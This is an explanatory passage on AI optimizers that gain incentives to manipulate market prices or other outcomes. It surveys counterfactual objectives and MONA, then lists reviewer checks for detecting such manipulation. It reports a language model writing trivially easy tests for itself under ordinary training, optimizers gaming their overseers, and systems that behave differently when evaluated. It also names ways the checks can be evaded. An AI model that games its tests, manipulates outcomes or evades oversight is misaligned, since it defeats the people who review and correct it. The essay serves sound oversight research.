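In one experiment, a person blocks the short path to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with the new objective takes the long path, but still uses the short one if the person has already fallen in by accident. An optimizer of this kind would take advantage of a low metal price that somebody else had caused, but its objective would not reward it for causing one.

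An optimizer with no incentive to move prices can still move them. The price-taking buyer raises the price from 20 to 46.7 just by buying what it needs. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation of news recommendations, the new objective slowed the change in readers' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method is therefore safe only if the side effects of ordinary behaviour are acceptable. It also requires a causal model of the market, and experiments generally can't measure effects over several steps without further assumptions.

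Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, add that this separation works cleanly when the variables are independent, which they often aren't in a market. Suppose an optimizer is rewarded for fast delivery but not for low prices, and suppliers deliver faster when demand is weak. The optimizer then has a reason to keep demand weak, which also keeps the price low.

The more recent *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) limits planning instead of singling out the price. It trains a system to maximise only the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, which the overseer must make without seeing how the action turns out. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own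 tests but wrote programs that did better on an independent set.

This should discourage a plan to buy metal in January to change the price in March, unless the overseer understands the plan and approves, but it wouldn't discourage a single order of 40 units that holds down today's price. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the system will miss good strategies that no overseer understands, and that it still has an incentive to influence the overseer. If the overseer is a person, the optimizer will also learn something from the approvals about how people judge plans, which an optimizer without human models is supposed to avoid.

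Training on fixed prices isn't a complete remedy either. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a model trained only on historical data may start to influence outcomes once it is in use and has information showing that it can. For forecasting systems, the paper proposes putting several in zero-sum competition, so that an outcome that is easier to forecast gives none of them an advantage over the rest.

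### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can run the optimizer twice, changing only the stated size of the market. Both sets of instructions give the metal's price as $1,000 a kilogram, but one puts world production at 100 tonnes a year and the other at 100,000 tonnes. A price taker should return the same design both times. If the design for the small market uses much less of the metal, the optimizer is probably allowing for its own effect on the price.

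A difference can have an innocent explanation, such as a reasonable concern about shortages, so the reviewer should also state that delivery is guaranteed. The check can miss a problem if the optimizer recognises the metal from its melting point and relies on what it already knows about the market. Using a made-up metal with slightly different properties would help. Random variation is another difficulty, even when the reviewer uses matched random numbers, as Tran and Yu did in their copied markets. If the design changes in 5 percent of repeated runs anyway, the reviewer needs about 140 runs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting an increase to 15 percent. Bengio and colleagues also note that some AI systems can detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour.

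The purchase schedule provides different evidence. A factory that uses 2.5 tonnes a month has no obvious engineering reason to buy 10 tonnes in January and nothing until May. There may be another reason, such as a supplier's minimum order or an expected strike, so the reviewer should rerun the optimizer with a price that doesn't respond to the firm's orders. If the purchases become even, the optimizer had timed them to affect the price or to limit its own effect on it. Limiting that effect is often legitimate, as when a fund splits a large order into smaller ones. Buying and selling at the same time is much harder to justify. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, the large trader did both for about 38 days in each cycle because doing so pushed the price up.

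This check misses anything that happens in a single order. It also misses a scheme spread across subsidiaries, or one built into the product, such as a design that uses a different metal for the first year so that the price of the preferred metal falls. The reviewer needs data on the combined purchases for every product and by every copy of the optimizer, which an individual firm may not be able to get.

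The reviewer can also compare the chosen design with one from a run at a fixed price, valuing both at that price. In the straight-line market, a run at 46.7 orders 53.3 units, while an optimizer given the supply curve orders 40. At 46.7, the smaller order is worth 89 less, so it can be the better choice only because it lowers the price.

The choice of fixed price can hide the problem, because at 60 the fixed-price run also orders 40 units and the two designs match. The reviewer should instead use the price at which a price taker's orders would settle. The comparison also shows no difference if only one design is workable, or if the optimizer uses its own market knowledge in both runs. When there is a difference, the reviewer can see how much of the forecast saving depends on moving the price, and the firm can decide whether it wants that saving. The difference isn't proof of misconduct, since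 an optimizer with a correct curve is supposed to order less.

Before the optimizer handles real purchases, the reviewer can adapt Krueger and colleagues' cooperation test. In a small artificial market, ordering one unit less than is best at the current price costs a little now but lowers the price next quarter. An optimizer that should consider only the current quarter should not order less to get that lower price. The reviewer has to repeat the test whenever the firm changes how it trains the optimizer or chooses between versions, because Krueger and colleagues' learners passed until the researchers began copying the best ones.
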